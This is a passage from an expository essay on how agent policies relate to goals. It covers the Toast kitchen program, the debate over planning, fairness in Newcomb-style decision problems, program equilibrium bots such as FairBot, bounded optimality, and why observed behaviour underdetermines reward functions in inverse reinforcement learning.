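The versions share the rule for one egg. Someone who tracked only the egg would see it go from broken to beaten in both whisk versions. It would stay broken for one extra tick in the version that washes the whisk, so the two match exactly only if the observer ignores ticks on which the egg doesn't change. Agre and Horswill draw the versions as different routes from the real kitchen to the one-egg kitchen, each of which gives a correct program. One route includes cleaning dirty tools, and another avoids that step by binding clean tools for as long as the supply lasts.

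Whether two cooks behave in the same way therefore depends on how an observer describes the states. A description with only one state would make all cooks alike, but it would meet the condition missing from Lemma 3 only for a goal that contains every state of the kitchen, which any policy achieves. A useful description has to keep enough detail to distinguish a cooked egg from a raw one.

### Where the goal is, and where the plan is

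Toast has goals in the form of data. A customer's order specifies a type of food, and the program works through a changing set of orders. The goal determines which foods to start and when to stop. It doesn't have to guide each action, because an egg's states change in only one direction.

Agre and Horswill also say that everything Toast uses to choose its actions is stored in the world. Toast has a set of orders, so this is true only if the orders count as part of the world, like slips of paper on a rail. This reading is reasonable, since customers are objects in the simulation too.

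The program contains no plan. It uses the state of the kitchen to tell which egg is in use, how far along it is and which tools are clean. If someone moved a half-cooked egg to the refrigerator, the location version would abandon it, because that version's only record of having started is where the egg is. The order of the steps depends partly on the eggs themselves, since nobody can beat an egg before breaking it.

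Agre and Horswill use the word "lifeworld" for an environment described in terms of the customary ways of doing things in it. Their main example outside the kitchen is a hospital. The staff could monitor every patient's level of infection and treat it whenever it became severe. Instead they routinely wash, wear masks and sterilise instruments, and would carry on even if the hospital temporarily had no patients. They assume a tongue depressor is clean if it is in its wrapper and dirty if it is in the bin. The depressor's location, like an egg's, saves them from having to find out or remember something that is hard to see.

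### The argument with planning

Toast came out of a dispute about plans. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, criticise the view that a plan is a kind of program. On that view, which they trace to a 1960 book by the psychologists Miller, Galanter and Pribram, a planner works out a sequence of actions and a simple mechanism carries it out. They object that such plans can take an impractical amount of computation to find, are disrupted by other agents' actions, and have to include too much detail. A further problem, which binding addresses in Toast, is how the mechanism connects a symbol in the plan, such as "block A", to an object in front of it.

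Their own program, Pengi, plays a video game in which a penguin kicks ice cubes at bees. In one position, the penguin has to go to a cube, kick it into line with a bee, go round to another side of the cube and kick it again. A planning program might make the same four moves, but it would make the last one because that was the fourth step of its plan, while Pengi would make it because its visual system had found a cube in line with a bee. Agre and Chapman regard Pengi's play as goal-directed even though Pengi uses no plans. They accept that many other activities need plans.

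The computer scientist Marcel Schoppers proposed giving agents a "universal plan", which is another name for a policy. Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that a table of such a policy must, in general, grow exponentially with the complexity of the task, so an agent has to do some thinking as it acts. For example, a dozen eggs with five possible states each have 5¹² (about 244 million) possible combinations of states. But the table for one egg has only five rows, and binding lets Toast use it for all twelve.

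Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that Ginsberg's argument applies to arbitrary functions and would also show that vision is impossible. Real tasks have structure, and a small amount of memory can greatly reduce the computation. Chapman's program Blockhead copies a stack of labelled blocks. With 45 blocks there are about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them using a circuit of 152 gates and a visual system that keeps track of a few marked points. The visual system reads the blocks' positions directly from the simulation, so the gate count leaves out most of the computation that vision requires. Blockhead still shows that a policy can cover an enormous number of situations without an enormous program. Other useful policies may need large programs, and Chapman agrees that many tasks require making and using plans.

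The roboticist Rodney Brooks took a firmer position on what should be inside the machine. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review with the same main title as Brooks's 1991 paper, quotes his later clarification. He denied having ruled out all representation and allowed robots partial models of the world, but rejected explicit representations of goals. Agre and Horswill take no such position in advance, because they analyse the activity first. If they had started by choosing a planner for Toast, they might have used search to make decisions that the kitchen already makes easy.

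Toast is better evidence that this method explains programs than that it helps to design them, because Agre and Horswill had written many versions of Toast before they worked out what those versions shared. The first paper on Toast appeared in 1992, five years before this analysis.

They also don't claim that Toast's design is widely applicable, and they don't think people can get through life without significant computation. The main limit they acknowledge is the assumption that people use objects in customary ways. People also improvise, for example by opening a lid with the handle of a spoon or fishing acorns out of a duct with a pen. Toast selects tools by type, so if every whisk disappeared, it couldn't beat an egg with a fork unless a programmer had listed forks in the table.

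## Decision problems where the policy is enough, and where it is not

Nothing in Toast's kitchen responds to how the cook decides. An egg breaks the same way whether the cook plans or looks up the next step, so two programs with the same policy make the same breakfast. Decision theorists also study environments that contain copies of the agent, people who predict it, or opponents who have read its program. In some of these the policy still determines the payoff, but in others the payoff also depends on how the agent decides.

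### Choosing the whole policy at once

Suppose a powerful being, whom decision theorists usually call Omega, copies a person and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. If they choose different letters, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing. A policy assigns a letter to each number, so there are four:

| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy gets |
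|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The problem is hard for an agent that starts from the number it has seen and asks which letter to choose, though the table makes it look trivial. An agent using the first version of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory chose in this way, comparing the logical consequences of each possible output for the input it had received, including those for other copies of the same program.

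Suppose copy 1 reasons that if it chooses A, copy 2 will also choose A. By symmetry, if it chooses B, copy 2 will choose B, so it expects to get nothing either way. Suppose instead that copy 1 reasons that if it chooses A, copy 2 will choose B. By symmetry, if it chooses B, copy 2 will choose A, so it expects $10 either way and might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

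In Dai's revised version, the agent ignores its number while it compares all four policies and selects one, and then looks up the letter for its number. Because the copies run the same program, they break the tie between the two good policies in the same way, and each gets $10. The original version could also succeed if its designer gave it suitably lopsided assumptions about the other copy, but the designer would have to solve the problem first. The revision helps copies that share a program and preferences, but it doesn't give agents with different preferences a way to reach a fair outcome.

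An agent that selects a policy in advance has to judge that policy by its prior, the probabilities the agent assigned before observing anything. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher MacAskill (2019), objects that this would make people ignore what they learn. In its example, someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but, after tasting both, prefers hummus, and so should obviously choose hummus. Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, replied that a policy specifies what to choose given what the agent knows. If the prior chance of preferring avocado was 60 per cent, "always avocado" gives the diner the better sandwich 60 per cent of the time, while "whichever I turn out to prefer" always does.

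The disagreement is harder to resolve when somebody has predicted the policy. In MacAskill's main example, a person must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but a predictor ran a simulation of the person and put a deadly bomb in that box if the simulation took the right-hand one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The person can see the bomb, along with a note explaining the prediction.

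If the simulation saw the same scene, and the person's policy is to take the left-hand box even with a bomb in it, the predictor will almost never put one there, so the policy kills the person once in 10²⁴ cases. The policy of avoiding the bomb costs $100 in nearly every case. Judged by the prior probabilities, the first policy is better for anyone who values their life at less than 10²⁶ dollars. Demski accepts this result because he thinks a decision problem should come with an account of how agents end up in it, and a policy's score should cover all the ways that can happen. MacAskill thinks that someone who knows exactly what each option will lead to should take the better one, which here means paying the $100.

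The calculation seems to give the right advice to an engineer who has to install a policy before the prediction. But it doesn't settle what the person looking at the bomb should do. MacAskill suggests judging acts and dispositions separately.

### Rewarding behaviour rather than procedure

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should ask which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. Its central example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take an opaque box alone or take a transparent box as well. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise it is empty. An agent who takes only the opaque box gets $990,000 on average, and one who takes both gets $11,000.

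Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes, because the choice can no longer change what is in them. They think the problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the problem is fair, meaning informally that "the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand".

Their example of an unfair problem involves "alphabetical decision theory", a rule for choosing whichever action comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could reward people who follow this rule and punish everyone else, including people who choose the same actions for better reasons. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a 2026 exchange on LessWrong, includes a similar case in which a government tortures everyone who believes functional decision theory. As one commenter points out, anyone can imagine such a world for any theory, so these cases don't help us choose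 between theories.

A decision problem can be fair even if the predictor reads the agent's source code, as long as the predictor uses the code only to forecast how many boxes the agent will take. Two programs that take one box then get the same treatment, whether they search, look up the answer or pick the option that comes first alphabetically. The problem is unfair if the predictor uses the code to find out whether the agent follows causal decision theory and punishes it if so.

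This suggests an exact test under which a problem is fair if behaviourally equivalent programs always get the same payoff. But two of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples pass this test and still seem unfair to them.

| Who gets the reward | Same payoff for the same policy? | Fair, according to Yudkowsky and Soares? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents whom the predictor expects to take one box | yes | yes |
| Agents who follow the alphabetical rule | no | no |
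| Agents who would take both boxes in a separate Newcomb's problem | yes | no |
| Agents who act differently from a copy of Fiona | yes | no |

The third case passes because a policy covers every situation, including the separate problem, but the phrase "in the dilemma at hand" rules it out. In the fourth, Fiona follows functional decision theory. Her copy does whatever she does, so she always loses, while an agent who happens to choose the other action wins. Fiona cannot win even though the payoff depends only on the action. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with how other agents do against copies of themselves, but they don't know how to construct such matching problems in general, and they don't formally define fairness.

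Even a predictor who cares only about the action can reward one procedure over another. *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*, another LessWrong thread, discusses a predictor who can foresee only simple algorithms. Suppose the predictor runs an agent's program for at most a thousand steps and leaves the opaque box empty if the program hasn't given an answer by then. A program that decides on one box after ten steps gets $1,000,000, while one that reaches the same decision after a million steps gets nothing.

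One contributor to the thread replies that the problem becomes fair if the agent and predictor meet repeatedly, because the predictor can learn the agent's policy from its past actions without analysing its code. Another has defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problem, but none of them covers ordinary programs. One class gives programs access to a "halting oracle", an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop.

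The thread also describes a bargaining game with this feature. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. A person who has heard that the other player is a powerful predictor writes 9, expecting it to foresee this and write 1. The predictor does both. The person doesn't know the predictor's policy and is relying on its reputation for predicting people. A player with the same policy but no such reputation might have done better.

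Critics reject the fairness condition for other reasons. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report on an earlier version of the paper, Schwarz argues that "depends only on" is ambiguous. Causal decision theorists can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Elsewhere Schwarz points out that the predictor gives people different options. If it expects someone to take one box, that person chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. Otherwise they choose between nothing and $1,000. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either case.

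MacAskill argues that saying a theory does best in fair problems is a weak argument when nobody has defined "fair". He describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Two people with the same policy but different nationalities then get different payoffs, so this version fails the fairness condition. Functional decision theory would probably recommend taking both boxes here, since the predictor isn't representing the agent's decision process. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, because the intuition in favour of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

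Another objection is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical device runs. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. Whether it adds correctly depends on what the sign means where the calculator is used. This is a serious problem for functional decision theory, which depends on identifying what else in the world is computing the agent's function. It matters less for the fairness condition, which requires only an agreed interpretation of the agent's inputs and actions.

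The condition therefore doesn't show that functional decision theory is right. It is more useful for sorting environments, because in a fair problem anyone who knows the agent's policy can work out the expected payoff without knowing how the agent decides.

### Programs that read each other

An opponent can gain from reading an agent's program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player is better off defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

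In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has the players submit programs that can read each other. This uses John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two files are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. The pair is a program equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing only their own program.

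The same idea works in other games. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can produce any combination of strategies that gives every player at least their threat point. All the players submit the same program, which plays the agreed strategies if the files match and punishes any one player whose file differs. The program checks which player it is acting for, so identical files can produce different actions, just as Dai's copies give different letters.

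This design is weak because it compares text. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch points out that the program will defect against a version of itself with one irrelevant comment added. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld also considers exact copies fragile and unlikely in practice. Even so, in the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament in which many entrants wrote programs that looked for a string meaning "I will cooperate with you". He doubts that this quite makes sense, but thinks simple text checks can be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation.

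*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the copy-matching program CliqueBot and proposes FairBot as an improvement. FairBot cooperates if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

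Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, each needing a proof about the other. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that they cooperate. Write □φ for "the axioms prove φ". The theorem says that if the axioms prove □φ → φ, they also prove φ. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Then:

1. □B → A and □A → B, because that is how FairBot works.
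2. □(A and B) → (A and B), because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
3. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

The proof doesn't require the two programs to have the same text, so FairBots in different programming languages also cooperate.

In this setting, a policy is a function from the opponent's program to an action. To test whether CliqueBot and FairBot respond to text or behaviour, we need to run each against two programs that have the same policy but different text. We can pair CliqueBot with a program that stores CliqueBot's text and cooperates only with opponents that match it. Adding a comment to CliqueBot would change its policy, because the new version compares opponents with its own text, so it cooperates with other commented copies and defects against the original. We can pair FairBot with JustBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to cooperate if it can prove that its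 opponent cooperates with FairBot.

| | Against an exact copy | Against a program with the same policy but different text |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | cooperates | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates |

CliqueBot's partner cooperates with it, so CliqueBot gets 3 and the partner gets 0, although they have the same policy.

Barasz and colleagues prove a general version of the result for FairBot. Any program whose action depends only on what it can prove about its opponent's actions will act the same way against behaviourally equivalent opponents. Their definition of equivalence is stricter than usual, because it requires a proof from the axioms that the two opponents always act alike.

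No program can search through infinitely many proofs. Critch's version, FairBotₖ, searches only proofs up to length k, and two copies cooperate if k is large enough. Levine lists how large k must be as an open problem. The limit also makes the opponent's procedure matter again. Suppose two programs always cooperate, one with a single line of code and the other through a computation so roundabout that any proof that it cooperates is longer than k. FairBotₖ cooperates with the first, if k is large enough for the short proof, and defects against the second.

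A program can also run its opponent's code instead of looking for a proof. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each must occasionally act without simulating. If each does this 5 per cent of the time, the chain of simulations stops after an average of 20 programs. Levine reports that supporters of this approach consider it more robust than proof-based cooperation.

Another drawback of FairBot is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, when it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot. The added check depends on what the opponent would do in a different match, so PrudentBot uses more of the opponent's policy than FairBot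 does.

No program does best against every opponent, since an opponent could cooperate with every program except that one. An opponent that responds only to behaviour can also punish a sensible choice. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so a program that sensibly defects against DefectBot loses TrollBot's cooperation.

### When computing takes time

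Computational limits on the players can also change which strategies are in equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem about a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. Players with unlimited computing power defect throughout in equilibrium. But if each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

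Russell and Subramanian use such limits to define good decision-making. A perfectly rational agent has the best agent function of all:

f_opt = argmax V(f, E), over all agent functions f

Here V is the value of a function or program in the environment E, and "argmax" picks out whatever gives the highest value. A bounded-optimal agent has the best program that its machine M can run:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that run on M

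Their example is a machine that sorts mail. It reads the address on each letter and must choose a bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose a letter in the right bin earns 1 and any other result earns 0. The machine has three decision rules, with speeds and success rates from one of Russell and Subramanian's examples. The first takes 2 seconds and is right 20 per cent of the time, the second takes 5 seconds and is right 50 per cent of the time, and the third takes 7 seconds and is right 70 per cent of the time. A program is a sequence of these rules, and at the deadline the machine follows the best rule that has finished. With a deadline of 6 seconds, the results include:

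| Program | Rules finished in time | Average earnings per letter |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | first | 0.2 |
| Second rule | second | 0.5 |
| Third rule | none | 0 |
| First rule, then second | first | 0.2 |

The policy "within 6 seconds, send each letter to the bin that the third rule would choose" would earn 0.7. It is a valid function from letters to bins, but no program on this machine can implement it in time. The bounded-optimal program runs the second rule alone. Running the quick rule first as a precaution is worse, because the second rule then finishes a second after the deadline. On a processor 20 per cent faster, the third rule would take about 5.8 seconds and become the best choice, although the letters, deadline and rewards would be the same.

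The best program also depends on the kind of time pressure. If there is no deadline but each second of running time takes a fixed amount off the score, the best program is the rule with the highest quality after that deduction. Each of these rules earns 0.1 per second of running time, so the third is best if the deduction is less than 0.1 per second, and the first loses least if it is more. The second rule, the best choice under the 6-second deadline, is never the only best choice. If there is instead a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, running the first rule before the second guards against an early deadline without lowering the average score. The second rule alone earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average, and running the first rule before it earns 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5, which is also 0.25.

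An engineer could work through these sums to find the best program and then install only the second rule. The sorter, like the corridor robot's table, would contain no record of the goal it was designed for.

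## Why a policy does not single out one goal

Someone who found the mail sorter running, with no designer to ask, might try to infer its goal from how it sorts. Even if they knew its whole policy and how the environment responds to each action, which is the best evidence behaviour can offer, several goals would still fit. The corridor robot is simple enough that we can count the goals that fit its policy.

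### Counting the goals

The robot's table is up, up, up, stay, down. A goal can be any set of offices, so there are 2⁵ = 32 candidate goals, including the empty set. For each one, we can check whether the table solves the problem, in Agre and Horswill's sense, from every starting office.

A robot that starts at office 3 never leaves, so the goal must contain 3. Any set of offices that contains 3 can be the goal, because the robot ends up at 3 wherever it starts. Each of the other four offices can be in the set or out of it, so the policy solves the problem for 2⁴ = 16 goals.

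To solve the problem and halt, the robot must also remain in the goal once it has entered. If office 0 is in the goal, 1 and 2 must be too, because the robot passes through them on its way to 3. If office 1 is in the goal, 2 must be as well. Office 4 can be in or out, since the robot goes straight from there to 3. That leaves 4 × 2 = 8 goals:

| Lower offices in the goal | Without office 4 | With office 4 |
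|---|---|---|
| none | {3} | {3, 4} |
| 2 | {2, 3} | {2, 3, 4} |
| 1 and 2 | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| 0, 1 and 2 | {0, 1, 2, 3} | {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} |

Demanding speed doesn't shorten the list, since the robot takes a shortest route to each of these eight goals from every start.

An observer who picks the smallest set, {3}, can be wrong about the goal. Suppose offices 3 and 4 both have chargers, and an engineer who wants the robot to end up at either one installs this table. The goal is then {3, 4}. The smallest set is still a sensible guess, because the largest set would fit any of the 243 policies.

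### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Researchers usually look for a reward function instead of a goal set. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning tries to work back from the policy to the reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives three algorithms for this, two for an observer who knows the whole policy and one for an observer who has seen only some of the behaviour it produces. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and all three algorithms had to deal with this.

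The simplest of these is a constant. If the robot gets the same reward at every step whatever it does, all 243 policies are optimal. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and colleagues, 2021) notes that earlier papers often used this example. Ng and Russell addressed the problem by looking for a reward under which the observed policy beats other policies by as much as possible.

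That excludes the constant, but it doesn't exclude a reward for doing whatever the agent does anyway. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point with a robot that does nothing but twitch. Shah was responding to an argument from theorems in decision theory. They show that an agent whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, and some people had concluded that a sufficiently capable AI system must pursue goals. But the twitching robot maximises a utility function too. Let h be the history so far and a the next action:

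U(h, a) = 1 if the robot's policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The robot scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score. The same construction works for every deterministic policy, and a constant score works if the robot twitches at random. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, extends the point to every object in the universe. For example, a rock perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to any others.

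Shah's conclusion is limited. AI systems may well turn out to have goals, but the theorems alone can't show it.

The reply is that the construction works but isn't always worth using. Writing down U for the twitching robot requires writing down its policy first, so the utility description is longer than the policy and predicts nothing more. Shah makes a related point in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, that a goal should help us predict what an agent will do in new circumstances. "Follow this particular policy" shouldn't count as a goal, and nor should "pick actions that start with the letter A", though Shah doesn't know how to draw the line in theory. Both points are reasonable, and they rule out the twitching robot's utility function. But they don't help much in choosing between {3} and {3, 4}, which are both short and look like ordinary goals.

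### Allowing rewards only for states

A stricter response is to let the reward depend only on the state the agent reaches, so that the reward can't just be a list of approved actions. Each office in the corridor then has a fixed reward, which the robot receives whenever it arrives or stays there. Suppose also that the robot discounts the future, so that each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9.

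Some behaviour now has no good explanation. For example, no assignment of rewards to offices makes shuttling between offices 3 and 4 forever a robot's only optimal policy. If one of the two offices has a higher reward, the robot would do better to stay there. If their rewards are equal, staying is just as good as moving.

The restriction also narrows down the original robot's goal. Suppose its table is the only optimal policy. A robot that starts in the office with the highest reward can't do better than to stay there. Under this table, the robot stays only in office 3, so office 3 must have the highest reward.

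But the other offices remain open. The table is the only optimal policy for both of these reward functions:

| Office | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Under reward A, a robot at office 1 could stay and collect 0.5 per step, worth 5 in total. Going up is better because two steps later it starts collecting 1 per step, worth 9 in total after discounting. If somebody locked office 3, the best place to wait would be office 1 under reward A and office 2 under reward B, but we cannot tell from the policy which the robot would prefer.

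The restriction also excludes some behaviour that has a purpose. A security guard who walks back and forth between two rooms is trying to check both regularly, but a reward that depends only on which room the guard is in can't express that purpose. The analyst could add the time since each room's last check to the state. But if the state can include anything from the past, it can include the whole history, and the restriction no longer excludes much.

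### Changing the reward without changing the policy

Rewards that depend on moves leave even more room. A well-known method for changing them is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and add a term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the corridor. As the robot moves from s₀ to s₁ to s₂ and so on, the added terms nearly all cancel:

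[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The total changes by an amount that depends only on where the robot starts, so the ranking of policies from that start stays the same. Suppose R₁ gives 1 for each move that ends at office 3, including "stay", and suppose Φ is 10 at office 3 and 0 elsewhere:

| Move | Original reward R₁ | Shaped reward R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| from 2 or 4 to 3 | 1 | 10 |
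| stay at 3 | 1 | 0 |
| from 3 to 2 or 4 | 0 | −10 |
| any other move | 0 | 0 |

The original reward function and the shaped version have the same optimal policy. The original rewards the robot for being at office 3, while the shaped version rewards it for arriving, penalises it for leaving and gives it nothing for being there.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much of a reward function different kinds of evidence determine. For an observer who knows all the optimal actions, the result is easy to apply to the corridor. Choose any number Ψ(s) for each office. For each of the 15 combinations of office and action, set

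R(s, a) = Ψ(s) − γΨ(s′) − L(s, a)

where s′ is the next office and L is a loss, equal to 0 for the action in the table and to any positive number for the other two. Every reward function of this kind makes the table the only optimal policy, and there are no others. So the observer can choose five numbers freely and another ten as long as they are positive. The policy reveals which five losses are zero, and nothing else about the reward.

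If Ψ is 10 everywhere and each positive loss is 1, the reward is 1 for each action in the table and 0 for every other action, so it no longer singles out office 3.

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. Skalse and colleagues consider Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose worse actions less often according to the formula

π(a | s) ∝ exp(−β L(s, a))

where L(s, a) is the loss from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the agent avoids losses. If β is 1 and the robot at office 3 stays about 2.7 times as often as it goes up, going up must cost it 1 unit, because e¹ ≈ 2.7. The probabilities show the size of each loss, whereas a perfect agent shows only which losses are zero. The observer can then recover the reward up to potential shaping and changes that leave the average reward for each action the same. This requires knowing β. Otherwise, a robot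 with strong preferences and a shaky hand looks the same as one with weak preferences and a steady hand.

Another way to learn more is to ask for comparisons, which a policy does not contain. Skalse and colleagues analyse a person who repeatedly judges which of two stretches of behaviour is better, and errs more often when the two are close in value. With unlimited data and exactly the right kind of error, these comparisons determine the reward for every move that can happen. This works partly because a stretch can be a single move or even empty, and the empty stretch gives the observer a zero point.

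A policy still doesn't determine the reward for moves that can't happen. A robot in the corridor can't go from office 2 to office 4 in one step, so its behaviour is compatible with any reward for that move. If somebody installed a moving walkway that carried the robot two offices at a time, a reward function learned in the old corridor could give the move any value. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which requires that the reward can vary with the destination.

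The observer may not know what the agent believes, either. Suppose a robot never checks an office for fire, although it could do so at a loss of 1. It may put the chance of fire at 1 in 1,000 and the loss from a missed fire at 500, or the chance at 1 in 2 and the loss at 1. The expected loss from not checking is 0.5 in both cases, so the check isn't worthwhile. Other choices could distinguish these two robots. But *Policy Alignment*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a result by the decision theorists Jeffrey and Bolker that some ways of changing an agent's probabilities and utilities together preserve all its choices, including hypothetical ones.

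### Planners and rewards

All these results assume that the agent is optimal or makes mistakes in a known way. People forget things, misjudge risks and give in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without knowing the agent's faults in advance. They call the link between reward and behaviour a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. It includes all the agent's skills, mistakes and biases. Their argument has four premises:

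1. An agent's policy is what its planner makes of its reward, so p(R) = π, and the observer knows only π and the environment.
2. For any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed policy.
3. Some absurd pairs of planner and reward are about as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than those.

If all four hold, neither more data about the policy nor a preference for simple explanations will lead the observer to the reasonable pair.

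The proof of the second premise takes one line, because a planner can ignore its reward and return π regardless. For the corridor, a reasonable pair might be a planner that looks ahead and a reward for being at office 3. These pairs all produce the same table:

| Planner | Reward | What the agent would be like |
|---|---|---|
| looks ahead for the highest total | 1 for each move that ends at office 3, otherwise 0 | wants to be at office 3 and plans well |
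| ignores the reward and returns the table | always 0 | wants nothing |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in the table, otherwise 0 | wants only to do what the table lists |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in the table, otherwise 0 | dislikes what the table lists and always does it |
| looks ahead for the lowest total | −1 for each move that ends at office 3, otherwise 0 | wants to avoid office 3 and plans as badly as possible |

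The alternatives needn't be absurd. A robot that wants to be at office 2 but always goes one office too far also has the same policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Given the shortest program for any pair that produces the policy, a few more instructions run its planner on its reward to get the policy, and a few more define a new planner that outputs this policy whatever the reward. The resulting program is only slightly longer than the original. The two pairs with immediate rewards are just as easy to build.

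Such a planner can use any program for the policy, so it does not have to store an enormous table. In a corridor with a million offices, for example, it could contain a search program whose target is office 700,000. The reward would be zero everywhere, and the goal would be part of the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann also try other ways to rule out the absurd pairs. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because ignoring a reward takes no time. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, because each absurd pair has a very simple planner or a very simple reward. Requiring the two to be equally complex would exclude these pairs, but an observer could still meet this requirement by using one absurd pair in some states and another in the rest.

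The argument shows only a limited amount about small cases, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and a few instructions make a big difference when the whole policy has five entries. The third premise is about large policies, such as a person's, in a language that can express these operations briefly.

### Is the reasonable pair more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the fourth premise but label it a conjecture. One of their reasons is that a reasonable account of a person has to include the exact size of each bias. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple method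 for separating people's preferences from their mistakes.

These are good reasons to think that the reasonable pair is complicated. But a person's policy is complicated too, and the premise requires a way to produce it that is shorter than the pair. If people's brains do something like planning for a reward, a description of that process could be the shortest program for their policy. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would contain that program plus something else.

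The reasonable pair also contains information that the policy lacks, such as which actions are mistakes. But every program for the policy contains something the policy lacks, so this doesn't make the pair longer than the others. A similar argument would count against physics, since one could replace the laws of nature with a "law" that lists every event, yet few people see this as a reason to stop looking for simple laws.

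Even if the fourth premise is false, the pair with both signs reversed remains. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that if a planner and a reward produce the policy, so does a pair of similar complexity with the opposite reward. A small difference in length could matter, because in the usual formal version of Occam's razor each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But it isn't clear which pair would be longer, since "choose the lowest" is as short as "choose the highest".

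For the corridor robot, the reversal may only change a label. An engineer would call the number a cost, and a program that minimises a cost is an ordinary planner. The sign matters when somebody builds an assistant to maximise the reward the observer inferred, because if that reward has the wrong sign, the assistant would keep the robot out of office 3.

An assistant can't avoid this by choosing a cautious policy. Its regret is the best possible total reward minus the total it achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function. If the assistant knows nothing about the planner, it can't rule out that reward function.

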